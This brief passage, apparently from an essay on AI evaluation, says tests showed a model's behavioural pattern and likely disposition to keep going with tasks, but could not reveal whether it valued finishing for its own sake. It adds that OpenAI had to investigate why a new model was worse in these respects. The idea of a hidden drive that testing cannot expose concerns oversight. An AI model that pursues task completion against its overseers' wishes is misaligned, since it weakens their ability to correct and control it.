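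The tests show a pattern of behaviour, and probably a disposition to keep going, but they can't show whether the model valued finishing tasks for its own sake. OpenAI had complete control over the model's parameters, but it still had to investigate why the new model was worse in these respects.
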